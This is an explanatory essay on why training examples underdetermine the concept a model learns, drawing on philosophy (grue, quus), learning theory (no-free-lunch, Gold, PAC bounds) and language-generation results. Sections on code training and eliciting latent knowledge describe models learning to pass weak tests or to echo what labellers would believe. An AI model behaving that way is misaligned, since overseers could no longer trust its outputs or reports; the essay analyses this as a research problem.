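# Concepts and their examples: why training data does not fix what a model learns

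## What is a concept, and what is an example of it?

A concept is a rule or standard that determines, for any possible case, whether the case falls under it. "Prime number", "chair", "correct Python code" and "true answer to a question" are all concepts. An example, or instance, is a particular case, usually with a label that records whether or how the concept applies to it, such as 7 labeled "prime" or 9 labeled "not prime".

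Most modern AI systems, including the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, get their abilities from examples. Developers have a concept in mind and gather cases, a person or a program labels them, and a training procedure adjusts the system until its outputs match the labels. But the concept covers infinitely many cases, and any collection of examples is finite. The numbers 3, 5 and 7, each labelled "prime", fit the concept "odd number" just as well as "prime number". When several hypotheses (candidate rules) fit all the examples equally well, the situation is called underdetermination.

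### Extension and intension

The extension of a concept is all the cases it covers, including those nobody has encountered. The concept's intension is the condition that determines which cases it covers. The extension of "even number" (0, 2, 4, 6 and so on) is infinite, so nobody can write it out in full, but its intension, divisibility by two, is easy to state. A list of examples contains only part of a concept's extension.

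Different conditions can pick out the same things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* gives an example from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. "Human" and "featherless biped" apply to the same creatures in the actual world, but the conditions differ because there could have been featherless bipeds that were not human. Carnap in effect treated a word's intension as a function that takes a full description of one way the world could be and returns the set of things the word applies to there. Two words share an intension only if they apply to the same things in every such description.

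On this view, some differences in wording never matter. No possible triangle is equilateral without being equiangular, so a learner that learned one condition instead of the other would never make a mistake. But a learner that learned "featherless biped" instead of "human" would make mistakes if a new kind of featherless biped appeared that wasn't human.

Counting examples also requires distinguishing types from tokens. A type is a general form, and a token is one occurrence of it. Liebesman's *Types and Tokens* gives the example of a note that reads "Remember: homework, homework, homework!", which contains four word tokens but only two word types. Similarly, a training set that repeats the same question fifty times has fifty tokens of one distinct case.

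### Sharp concepts and loose ones

Philosophers disagree about what a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) sets out three main views, on which a concept is a mental representation, an ability (such as the ability to tell cats from non-cats), or an abstract object (such as the meaning of a word). A standard that settles every possible case, including those no one has considered, is closest to the abstract object. Psychologists usually use "concept" for the mental representation and "category" for the set of things in the world. The ideas of a standard and a mental representation are both useful in machine learning, because the standard developers intend may not match whatever in the trained model produces its outputs.

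A separate dispute is about how concepts are structured. On the classical theory, a concept has a definition, a set of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. The stock example is "bachelor", defined as an unmarried man. But Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho point out in *Concepts and Categorization* that few people would call the pope a bachelor. Wittgenstein's example, "game", is even harder to define. No proposed definition includes Frisbee, professional baseball and roulette while excluding wars and debates.

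In prototype theory, a concept is a summary of typical features rather than a definition, and a thing falls under the concept if it has enough of those features. This would explain why people classify an apple as a fruit faster than they classify a plum as one. In exemplar theory, a person stores the individual cases they have met, rather than a summary, and judges a new case by its similarity to the stored cases.

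It is hard to tell from behaviour which of these a person is using. In a 1968 experiment that Goldstone and colleagues describe, Posner and Keele trained people to sort patterns of dots, each a distortion of an original that the learners never saw. Afterwards, the learners sorted the originals better than new distortions. Posner and Keele concluded that people had extracted a prototype. Exemplar theorists replied that the original is, on average, more similar to the stored distortions than a new distortion is, so people could get the same result without a prototype, by adding up a pattern's similarities to the stored distortions.

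"Correct code" is near the sharp end of this scale, provided there is a specification, meaning a statement of what an output must satisfy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, a system is correct when it complies with its specification. The logician Raymond Turner describes a specification as having "correctness jurisdiction" over the thing built. No correct program is a more typical example than another, and a program that gives the wrong output for one permitted input in a billion is incorrect.

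The specification can still miss what people wanted. The same entry gives the example of customers who want a phone app to filter out annoying calls from call centres. A specification might require the app to keep a blacklist of numbers, update it every few days and block any caller on it. A program that did this would be correct, but a call centre with a new number would still get through and annoy the customer.

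"Question answering" is only partly well defined. It is clear-cut whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, but a good answer also depends on length, relevance, and how the reply handles a question that rests on a false assumption. For these qualities, resemblance to other good answers probably matters more than any definition.

### What training computes

A model of the kind in question is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, its weights. Training needs a way to score the model on a case. In supervised learning the score is a loss, a number that grows as the model's output departs from the mark. If the examples are x₁ to xₙ with marks y₁ to yₙ, and f(x; w) is the model's output on x with weights w, the procedure computes an average such as

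L(w) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁; w), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ; w), yₙ)]

where ℓ measures the error on one case. It then changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers L, and repeats this many times. The concept appears nowhere in the formula. Only the n cases and their marks do.

Reinforcement learning looks different, because the model produces its own attempts and nobody has to supply a correct output in advance. An episode is one attempt, from the task to the finished result, and a reward is its score. The formal aim is to maximise the expected reward over all the episodes that could occur. In practice, training computes the reward only for a sample of episodes that the model produces, then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

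*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) covers both cases with one definition. It defines a training strategy as an objective, a sampling procedure that builds a dataset, and an algorithm that turns an initial model and the dataset into a trained model. The objective can depend only on what the developers can observe.

### Two small cases

Suppose the intended function returns the largest number in a list. A specification could require that the output be in the list and that no number in the list exceed it. No output can meet this requirement for an empty list, so the specification has to exclude empty lists or handle them separately. The developers write three tests: [1,2,3] gives 3, [4,9] gives 9, and [5] gives 5. Three quite different programs pass all three tests.

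| Program | [1,2,3] | [4,9] | [5] | [7,2] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return the largest number | 3 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Return the last element | 3 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Look the list up in a table of the three tests | 3 | 9 | 5 | no entry |

The list [7,2] shows that both "return the last element" and the lookup table differ from the intended concept. The first is a rule that covers every non-empty list, but it is the wrong rule. The lookup table only memorises the training examples and contains no rule that extends to new ones. It resembles an exemplar theorist's store of cases without the similarity measure.

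Adding [7,2] to the tests helps, but wrong programs can still pass. The table passes once it gains a fourth row. A program that returns the larger of the first and last elements also passes, and fails only on lists like [1,8,2], where the largest element is neither first nor last. However many tests are added, other programs will also pass them. Which one a learner arrives at depends on its inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it prefer one hypothesis over others that fit the same examples.

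Some alternatives are not rivals in this sense. One program might scan the list and keep the largest number so far, and another might sort the list and take the last number. Their methods differ, but they give the same answer for every list, just as "equilateral" and "equiangular" describe the same triangles.

For question answering, suppose an annotator, a person whom the developers employ to write model answers, supplies these pairs:

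- What is the capital of France? Paris.
- How many legs does a spider have? Eight.
- What is 12 times 12? 144.

All three fit both the rule "give the true answer" and the rule "give the answer the annotator would write". The rules give different answers to a question that the annotator gets wrong. If the annotator believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the first rule gives "Canberra" and the second gives "Sydney".

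In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named two models of this kind. The "direct translator" reports in human terms what the model has worked out about a situation. The "human simulator" works out and reports what a person would conclude from the evidence that person can see. On a training set in which the people are always right, the two give identical answers and therefore have identical loss, so a procedure that adjusts weights by loss alone cannot distinguish them.

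### Three ways for examples to fall short

For a case x, let c(x) be the verdict that the concept implies and m(x) the mark that x actually receives. Training uses n pairs (x, m(x)), with each x drawn from a training distribution, which determines how often each kind of case appears. Developers want the trained model to match c on every case it will be given. There are three separate obstacles to this, and they need different fixes.

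**The sample is finite.** This shortfall remains even if the source covers every kind of case and every example is marked correctly. More examples reduce it, often quickly. In a list of ten different numbers in random order, the last number is the largest one time in ten, so a program that returns the last number instead of the largest passes three such tests one time in a thousand. Rare faults are harder to catch. A program that fails on one list in a million passes a thousand random tests about 99.9% of the time.

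**The training distribution leaves out some kinds of cases.** The lists [1,2,3], [4,9] and [5] all happen to be in ascending order. If the source produces only ascending lists, "return the last element" passes every test, and a million more tests from that source would not reveal the fault. The fault appears under distribution shift, when the cases in use differ from those in training.

Omissions like this are often deliberate, because nobody can label the missing cases reliably. Christiano and colleagues consider training only on situations simple enough for people to be confident of the answer, in the hope that the model will also answer honestly in harder ones. Friedl and colleagues describe a model trained on a human engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. The training set leaves out snippets with faults too subtle for the engineer to detect. Even if every label in it is right,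 the model could learn to predict either the correct label or the label the engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training, but they give different labels to snippets with subtle faults.

**The marks may differ from the concept.** If the developer adds the test [7,2] and mistakenly records the expected output as 2, "return the last element" passes all four tests and the correct program fails one. The annotator's "Sydney" has the same effect, since the rule "give the answer the annotator would write" fits that mark and "give the true answer" does not. Christiano and colleagues argue that if the human labels contain any mistake, the learning process favours, of their two models, the human simulator, which copies the mistake. A larger sample makes this worse if the same mistake recurs, because it adds evidence for the wrong rule.

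### Code has two layers of examples

The largest-number function is a single task, but a developer who trains a coding model wants it to write correct code for whatever specification it receives. The concept "correct code" therefore applies to pairs of a specification and a program, and training samples both the specifications and the programs.

The upper layer is a sample of perhaps ten thousand tasks, including the largest-number function, that represents all the programming tasks people might set. The lower layer is a sample of tests for each task, which represents all the inputs the program might receive. In a simple reinforcement-learning set-up, the model writes a program for a sampled task, a test runner executes it on that task's tests, and the reward is 1 if every output matches the expected one and 0 otherwise.

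The sample at each layer can be too narrow. The tasks may all be short, self-contained exercises, with none that resemble changing a large existing program. The tests for a task may all use ascending lists. The question-answering pairs have only the upper layer, because the annotator supplies the answer directly and no second sample is used to mark it.

In code, the marks in the upper layer come from the tests in the lower one. If the model writes "return the last element" and passes all three tests, the program gets the same full reward as a correct one. The lower layer has too few tests of too few kinds, so an incorrect program is marked correct in the upper layer. Adding more tasks with equally weak tests does not fix this. Ten thousand tasks with three tests each have thirty thousand tests in total, but only three of them check any given program, and a model that has learned "write whatever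 passes the tests" can get full reward on every task.

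## Why do examples not settle which concept was meant?

Suppose objects differ only in whether they are large, whether they are red, and whether they are round. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such objects. A concept gives each object a "yes" or a "no", so there are 2^8 = 256 concepts, if we count conditions that pick out the same objects as one concept. A teacher has one of these concepts in mind and correctly labels five of the objects. Each label rules out exactly half of the remaining concepts, because they come in pairs that differ only on the object being labeled. After five labels, 8 of the 256 concepts still fit.

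The eight survivors agree on the five labelled objects. On the other three objects they run through every possible combination of answers:

| Unlabelled object | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, red, round | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Large, not red, round | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Large, red, round | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

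Every row has four yeses and four noes. A learner that has only the five labels and weights all the surviving concepts equally therefore has no reason to favor yes or no for any of the three unlabelled objects. After two more labels, two concepts remain, and they disagree about the eighth object, so the learner still has no reason to favor either answer for it.

With n yes/no attributes, there are 2^n possible objects and 2^(2^n) possible concepts. After m different objects have been labeled, 2^(2^n − m) concepts are still consistent with the labels. Four attributes give 65,536 concepts, and five give about 4.3 billion. Yudkowsky (2008) works out the case of forty attributes in *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*. There are then 2^40 objects, a little over a trillion, and 2^(2^40) concepts, a number with about 331 billion digits. Forty yes/no attributes take only five bytes,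 enough to store a five-letter word, and questions and programs are much longer.

### Why a learner needs a bias

Yudkowsky also shows how a learner can narrow the range of possible concepts, with an example from a textbook by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. The concept is "good days for tennis". A day has a sky (sunny, cloudy or rainy), an air temperature (warm or cold), a humidity (normal or high) and a wind (strong or weak), which makes 24 possible days and 2^24 = 16,777,216 concepts. If the learner can only consider lists of requirements, such as "warm and humid, whatever the sky and wind", there are only 109 concepts, including one that rejects every day.

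Suppose the learner now sees three labelled days. Two sunny, warm, humid days, one with strong wind and one with weak, are good. A rainy, cold, humid day with strong wind is bad. These labels fit 2,097,152 of the 16,777,216 concepts but only six of the 109 lists. Under all six, any day that is neither sunny nor warm is bad, so a learner restricted to lists can classify seven days it has never seen. The same restriction makes the forty-attribute case manageable, since as few as 64 examples could single out one list if each example halved the number left.

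But no list of requirements can express "sunny or warm". If the teacher meant that, the learner will never find it, however many days it sees.

Mitchell made the general argument in a 1980 report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, which is also the source of the usual definition of inductive bias. Gordon and desJardins (1995) quote that definition and build on it in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*. A learner with no bias starts with every possible concept and drops one only when a label contradicts it. The remaining concepts all agree on the objects it has seen but split evenly on any other object, as in the table, so a vote among them is always a tie. The learner can only repeat the labels it was given, which makes it equivalent to the lookup table that passed three tests for the largest-number function.

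So any learner that makes a prediction about a new case has added something that was not in its examples. This bias may exclude some concepts from the start, as the tennis learner's does, or it may allow every concept but favor some, such as the simpler ones. Learning the bias from data doesn't avoid the problem, because the process that learns it is also a learner with its own bias. Yudkowsky compares the number of concepts that a learner excludes in advance with the number that evidence excludes, and concludes that learning is "nearly all inductive bias".

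### What "no free lunch" means

In the 1990s the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert turned this kind of counting into theorems about error. In the example with eight objects, five of them labelled, eight concepts fit the labels. Any learner's predictions for the three unseen objects will match one of these concepts exactly, differ from three of them on one object, differ from another three on two objects, and differ from the last on all three. Averaged over the eight concepts, the learner is wrong on exactly half of the unseen objects. This holds whatever the learner predicts, so a careful learner and a perverse one have the same average error.

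Every learning algorithm has the same expected error on cases outside its training set if all possible ways of labelling the cases count equally (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021, *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*). Wolpert took this to mean that nobody can justify even standard methods without assumptions. Cross-validation, for example, holds back part of the data and chooses the algorithm that does best on that part. Averaged over all labellings, it does only as well as anti-cross-validation, which chooses the algorithm that does worst. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) grants that it is hard to produce a problem on which anti-cross-validation wins, but maintains that there must be as many of these as problems on which cross-validation wins, if each problem is weighted by the margin of the win.

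Real learners can beat the average because the problems people give them are not spread evenly over all labellings. The theorems therefore do not imply that all algorithms do equally well in practice, although people often read them that way, and Wolpert explicitly disclaimed that reading. The theorems also leave out performance on cases the learner has already seen.

The weak point is the assumption that all labellings are equally likely. Under that assumption, the label of one object carries no information about the label of any other, so nothing can be learned from examples. Rao and colleagues made this criticism in 1995, and von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, also conclude that learning is possible only if one excludes such artificial cases. Wolpert answered that anyone who thinks their algorithm suits the world should show that it does. Sterkenburg and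 Grünwald reply that treating all labellings as equally likely is also an assumption about the world, which Wolpert should have justified and never did.

I think they are right about that, but

 a weaker claim survives without the even spread. For any rule that leads from data alone to verdicts, there is some situation in which that rule does badly while another rule does well. No learner is universal. An algorithm that does well on one family of problems does so because its bias suits them.

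### Positive examples only

A limited set of examples can fit more than one concept. In 1967 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold proved that even an endless supply can fail to settle which concept was meant if every example is positive, meaning that it falls under the concept. Much training data contains only positive examples. A collection of good English sentences, for instance, contains no bad sentences marked as bad.

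Gold's theorem is about languages, but a "language" here is just a set of strings, so the theorem applies equally to sets of numbers. The learner knows a list of candidate sets, one of which is the target. An imagined adversary picks the target and shows the learner its members one at a time, in any order and with repeats allowed, as long as every member eventually appears. After each example, the learner guesses a set. It identifies the target "in the limit" if its guesses are all correct from some point on, even if it doesn't know it has reached that point.

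Suppose the candidates are {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, together with the set of all positive integers, and some learner could identify every one of them. An adversary shows the learner 1 repeatedly until it guesses {1}. The learner must eventually make this guess, because an endless run of 1s includes every member of {1} and nothing else. The adversary then adds 2 and repeats 1 and 2 until the learner guesses {1, 2}, then adds 3, and so on.

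Any learner will fail to identify at least one of the candidate sets. If it ever stops updating its guess to include new numbers, it fails to identify the finite set shown so far. If it never stops, the adversary eventually shows every positive integer, and the learner changes its guess infinitely often, so it never settles on the set of all positive integers.

*Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) gives the proof for any infinite chain of sets, each inside the next, together with the set that combines them all. According to *Language learnability in the limit for general metrics* (Alves, 2021), Gold's own version covers any class that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite language. The regular languages are one such class. They are the languages that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise, and they are far simpler than English.

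The learner fails because a guess can be too large without any positive example contradicting it. If the target is {1, 2, 3} and the learner guesses "all positive integers", every example it sees will fit. Negative examples remove the difficulty. If the adversary must also eventually say which numbers are outside the target, the learner can guess "all positive integers" until a number is marked "no", and from then on guess the set of numbers marked "yes" so far.

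Johnson wrote partly to correct misreadings of Gold's theorem among psychologists and philosophers. Any single language, however complicated, is trivially learnable in Gold's sense by a learner that always guesses it, though some readers took the theorem to show otherwise. Having infinitely many candidates doesn't by itself make a class unlearnable either, since a single example identifies the target if the languages share no strings. The theorem covers every learner, though others thought it covered only learners without biases. A bias helps a learner identify some languages in the class only by preventing it from identifying others. For example, a learner that never guesses "all positive integers" can identify every finite set in the chain, but it will always be wrong if the target is the infinite one.

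### Producing instances without identifying the concept

A language model has to produce new members of the set that its training text came from, but it doesn't have to identify that set. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) kept Gold's game and changed only the goal. After each example, the learner must output a string it has not yet seen, without feedback on whether earlier outputs were right. It succeeds if, from some point on, every output belongs to the target language. They proved that one algorithm succeeds for every countable collection of infinite languages (one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), even though identification is impossible for many of these collections.

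Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example in which a learner sees members of an unknown sequence of evenly spaced whole numbers. The sequence either has a starting point and runs upwards forever, or runs forever in both directions. If the learner sees 3 and 13, the spacing could be 10, 5, 2 or 1, and no finite number of examples can establish that the sequence has no lowest member. They prove that no learner can identify every such sequence. But every sequence that contains 3 and 13 also contains 23, 33, 43 and so on, so the learner can keep producing correct members forever.

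In harder cases, no new string belongs to all the remaining candidates, and the learner needs a subtler method. Generating from the first language on the list that fits the examples will fail if a language that contains the whole target plus other strings comes before the target, because no positive example can rule that language out.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan instead look for "critical" languages. A language is critical if it fits all the examples so far and is contained in every earlier language on the list that also fits. At step t, the learner considers the first t languages and generates from the last critical one.

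To see why this works, suppose the target is number 50 on the list. If one of the 49 earlier languages doesn't contain the whole target, the adversary must eventually show a string that the language lacks, which eliminates it. After some finite time, every remaining earlier language contains the target, so the target is critical and stays critical, though the learner never finds out that this time has come. From then on, any critical language further down the list contains only strings from the target, so its strings are safe to output.

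However many correct new examples a learner produces, they may all fit more than one concept. A long run of correct outputs is therefore weak evidence that a model has identified the intended concept.

### Valid but narrow

Kleinberg and Mullainathan themselves pointed out a drawback of the method. Because the learner can never determine when it is safe, it keeps moving to smaller languages, and its outputs may come from an ever smaller part of the target. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a generator of English that only produces sentences calling itself good, adding one more "very" each time. It never makes a mistake but covers almost none of English. Researchers call avoiding mistakes validity and covering the language breadth, and they have spent the past two years working out how far these goals conflict.

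The conflict is severe if breadth means covering everything. In *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas studied examples drawn at random from the target language instead of chosen by an adversary. They proved that if a collection of languages is not identifiable in Gold's sense, no generator in a broad family can be both valid and able to produce every unseen string. The family includes any system that writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, as today's language models do. Their companion paper, *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), removes the restriction to that family in Gold's setting and proves that full breadth is possible exactly when identification is. Letting the generator miss finitely many strings makes breadth possible for some additional collections, but not for the regular languages.

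Negative examples help here too. Kalavasis and colleagues showed that validity and full breadth are compatible for every countable collection when negative examples are available. They suggest this is one reason feedback on a model's bad outputs, given after its initial training on text, may matter so much.

A less demanding measure gives a better result. In *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025), Kleinberg and Wei listed the target's strings in a fixed order, perhaps by importance, and asked what fraction of the first n the generator produces before the adversary shows them, as n grows. For the 2024 algorithm, this fraction can fall to zero. They found another algorithm that always achieves at least 1/8, and in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) they raised the guarantee to 1/2.

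One half is the best possible score even for a generator that knows the target from the start, because the adversary can always show the next string in the order first and so claim every other one. On this measure, not knowing the target does not lower the best possible score in the long run. Cai and colleagues found a much simpler algorithm with the same guarantee. It considers more candidates only after its current guess has survived for a very long time, so wrong guesses use up a negligible share of the strings. They also showed that a generator that makes random choices can reach 1 − 1/e, about 63%, if the adversary must fix its order in advance.

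However, an average over the first n strings can hide large gaps. For example, if we delete a run of k + 1 whole numbers starting at 2^k, for every k, the gaps grow without limit, yet the fraction of numbers that remain tends to 1. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, therefore required good coverage in every large region, where a region might stand for a topic or a style. They proved that, for some collections, every generator that is eventually valid must leave arbitrarily large regions almost empty.

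*Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) gives the exact best coverage for strings arranged along a line. This can be any value from 0 to 1/2, depending on the collection, and a single generator can achieve the best value for every possible target. If the strings vary along two or more dimensions, a generator that does as well as possible for one target may have to do worse for another, and its designer then has to choose which possible targets matter most.

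These results all describe what happens eventually, and for an infinite collection there is no general bound on how long that takes, so they can't predict how many examples a particular language model needs. They do establish that producing instances of a concept, covering its whole extension and identifying the concept are different achievements, and that success at the easiest doesn't guarantee success at the others.

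### Grue

Philosophers reached the problem by another route. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman defined a new colour word, "grue". Choose some future date. An object is grue if someone examines it before that date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green, and every one is also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses disagree about emeralds that people first examine after the date. (No emerald has to change colour for the second hypothesis to be true. The emeralds still in the ground would simply have been blue all along.)

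Real software has similar cases. Some programs store the time as a count of seconds since 1970, in a format that reaches its maximum on 19 January 2038. These programs give correct dates until then and wrong ones afterwards. A test that uses only earlier dates can't distinguish them from correct programs.

Whether a concept looks simple depends on the vocabulary one starts with. Goodman argued this in reply to the objection that "grue" is suspect because its definition mentions a date. He added a second word, "bleen", defined like "grue" but with blue and green swapped. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention the date to define "green", as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen".

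Goodman's own solution was that when two hypotheses conflict, we should prefer the one whose terms are more entrenched, meaning that people have used them more often in predictions. People have used "green" in many predictions and "grue" in none. New scientific terms can inherit some entrenchment from related older ones. Entrenchment describes human practice fairly well, but it is weaker as a justification because it gives no reason to expect that the concepts people happen to have used will keep working.

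Other philosophers looked to the world instead of to language. W. V. Quine, in his 1969 essay "Natural Kinds", and later David Lewis held that some properties mark real similarities between things and others don't. Green things resemble one another in a way that grue things do not. Even if that is right, a learner still needs a sense of similarity that matches the real similarities. Quine thought that natural selection had given humans a roughly suitable sense, since creatures that generalised badly tended to die young. He accepted that this explanation itself relies on induction, because it rests on past observation.

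Sterkenburg and Grünwald read Goodman's riddle as a problem about describing induction, separate from the problem of justifying it. Even if we knew that past patterns would continue, we would still have to say which of the many past patterns would do so.

### Quus

Saul Kripke gives a more radical version in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Somebody asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, "quus". If x and y are both below 57, x quus y is the same as x + y. Otherwise it is 5. If you meant quus, you should have answered 5 to be consistent with your past usage.

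The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125, but asks which fact about you makes it true that you meant plus. Your past answers don't settle this, because they fit both functions. Nor does it help to say that you learned a general procedure, such as counting out two heaps of marbles and then counting them together. You have also applied the word "count" only finitely often, so the sceptic can reinterpret it in the same way.

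Kripke raised several objections to the natural view that your dispositions settle what you meant. On this view, you meant plus because you would have said 125 if someone had asked you for 68 + 57, even though you had never worked it out. But your dispositions are finite too, because some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them. People are also disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry, and a mistake doesn't change what they mean. Kripke's most important objection is that a disposition is only a fact about what you *would* answer, while meaning plus determines what you *should* answer.

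Defenders of dispositions reply that what you meant depends on the answers you would give under ideal conditions, with unlimited time and memory and no slips. Kripke doubted that anyone could know what a person with an unlimited brain would say, and argued that we must already know what the person meant to call an answer a slip. The philosopher Jerry Fodor answered the first objection by pointing out that scientists rely on laws about ideal gases without knowing everything that would happen if such gases existed.

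Lewis applied his view of natural properties to this problem too. On his view, addition is a more natural function than quus, so a person whose usage fits both means addition. This may work for arithmetic, but it helps less with "game" or "good answer", where no candidate is clearly the most natural.

Kripke found a different reply in Wittgenstein, which concedes that no fact about an individual settles what that person means. On this account, we say that people mean plus when their answers agree with the community's often enough, and we correct anyone who answers 5 instead of 125. Critics object that the community's past usage is finite too, so the sceptic can ask whether the whole community means quus. They also object that if agreement made an answer right, a whole community could never make the same mistake. On Kripke's reading, though, agreement only determines when people are entitled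 to say that someone means plus, not whether 125 is the right answer.

### Not knowing, and nothing to know

In the count of eight objects, the teacher has a definite concept in mind, but the learner doesn't know which one. The emeralds still in the ground already have a colour. Both questions have an answer, which a learner could find by seeing more cases or by asking. Kripke's sceptic raises a different problem, claiming that there is no answer to find. According to the sceptic, even someone who knew all your past behaviour and every thought you had ever had could not tell whether you meant plus or quus.

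Most failures in machine learning involve questions that have a correct answer. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, an engineer misses a subtle fault in a program, but there is still a fact about whether the program is correct. Their formal impossibility result is about whether training can make a model report such facts.

But the second kind also occurs, and one can recognise it without accepting Kripke's general scepticism. One example is the function that returns the largest number in a list. Python, like most programming languages, has a special value called "not a number", which stands for the result of an undefined calculation and is neither larger nor smaller than anything. Given a list containing this value and the number 1, Python's built-in maximum function returns whichever comes first. A developer who never considered whether the function should ignore the value, return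 it, or stop with an error probably didn't intend any of the three.

Suppose the instructions to annotators for a question-answering dataset don't mention questions that rest on a false assumption. One annotator corrects the assumption, and another answers as though it were true. If the developers had not considered such questions, neither annotator has departed from what the developers meant.

If the developers have a definite concept in mind that the learner doesn't know, more examples can help, especially negative examples and ones that distinguish between the likely candidates. If the developers' intention doesn't cover a case, their past examples can't reveal the right label, however many there are, and somebody has to decide. If the developers don't, the label will depend on whichever annotator happens to get the case, or on the learner's bias.

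## How can a learner get from examples to a concept at all?

A learner with no bias can only repeat the labels it has seen, so learning depends on a bias that suits the problem. The tennis learner had a crude bias. It considered only 109 lists of requirements and treated them all alike. A more flexible learner ranks its hypotheses. It can still adopt "sunny or warm", which it ranks low, but only if no higher-ranked hypothesis fits the examples.

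A prior expresses such a ranking as a set of weights, adding up to 1, that the learner gives to the hypotheses before it sees any examples. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) uses priors to distinguish a model's support, which is the range of datasets it could account for at all, from its inductive biases, which are the relative probabilities it gives those datasets. The tennis learner has a small support, but a learner with a ranking can have an enormous one and still learn from few examples if its weights suit the problem.

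### How many examples are enough?

Even a crude restriction on the hypotheses a learner considers comes with a guarantee. This guarantee comes from the theory of PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove the basic result for a finite set H of hypotheses in *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014).

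Call a hypothesis bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases. A bad hypothesis agrees with the label of one randomly drawn example with probability at most 1 − ε, and with all m labels with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is never more than e^(−εm). If H contains |H| hypotheses, the chance that any bad one fits all m examples is at most |H| × e^(−εm). That chance is no more than δ if

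m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

With 2^20 hypotheses, a little over a million, and ε and δ both set to 0.01, ln|H| is 13.86 and ln(1/δ) is 4.61. Dividing their sum by ε gives about 1,847 examples. Squaring the number of hypotheses, to about a trillion, raises this only to 3,234. But if objects have forty yes/no attributes and any concept is allowed, there are 2^(2^40) concepts, and the formula gives about 76 trillion examples, 69 times the number of objects.

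With 1,847 examples, there is at least a 99% chance that every hypothesis in H that fits them all is wrong on at most 1% of new cases, so the learner can pick any of these. The proof assumes that the learner fixed H before seeing the examples, that some hypothesis in H makes no errors, and that the examples are independent draws from the same source as the new cases. If no hypothesis in H is perfect, each one's error on the examples will still probably be close to its true error, given enough examples. Bringing the two within 0.01 of each other for every hypothesis takes about 95,800 examples, by a formula in *Lecture-06*, from a course on PAC learning at the Indian Institute of Science.

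"Wrong" here means "different from the mark". If the source produces only ascending lists, "return the last element" makes no errors and meets the guarantee. If the annotator always marks "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, a model that answers "Sydney" also counts as correct. The permitted 1% of errors can also all fall on one kind of case, such as lists that contain a negative number, if these make up 1% of the source. So the theory deals with the finite sample, but not with missing kinds of cases or mistaken marks.

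The proof can handle a ranking with one small change. Each hypothesis h gets a share of the failure probability δ in proportion to its prior, P(h), instead of an equal share. Then ln(1/P(h)) replaces ln|H|. At the same ε and δ, a hypothesis with a prior of 1/2^10 needs 1,154 examples and one with a prior of 1/2^100 needs 7,392. The set of hypotheses can now be infinite. The learner can use any prior fixed in advance, but the guarantee is weak if the right hypothesis has a very low prior.

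### The number game

The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum studied how people learn concepts from a handful of positive examples. *Bayesian concept learning* (Murphy, 2006) describes one of his experiments, a game with the whole numbers from 1 to 100. Players see a few numbers that fall under an unknown concept and judge which other numbers do too. After seeing only 16, they are unsure, because 32 is also a power of two, 17 is close to 16, and 6 shares a digit with it. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they settle on powers of two, although "even numbers" fits the examples just as well.

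Bayes' rule explains the choice. A hypothesis's weight after the examples is proportional to its prior multiplied by its likelihood, the probability of getting those examples if the hypothesis is true. If each example is a random pick from the concept, a concept with k members produces any particular sequence of n examples with probability (1/k)^n. There are 6 powers of two up to 100 (leaving out 1) and 50 even numbers, so the likelihoods of the four examples are (1/6)^4, or 1 in 1,296, and (1/50)^4, or 1 in 6,250,000. The likelihood ratio in favour of powers of two is about 8 to 1 after the first example and (50/6)^4, or about 4,800 to 1, after all four.

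Under this size principle, each new example makes smaller hypotheses more probable relative to larger ones, as long as both fit the examples. If the concept were "even numbers", four random picks would be very unlikely to all be powers of two. Tenenbaum also applied the principle to measurements. Suppose a learner sees the cholesterol and insulin levels of healthy people only, and each healthy range has an unknown minimum and maximum. With more examples, ranges much wider than the data quickly become less probable, even though the learner has seen no unhealthy people.

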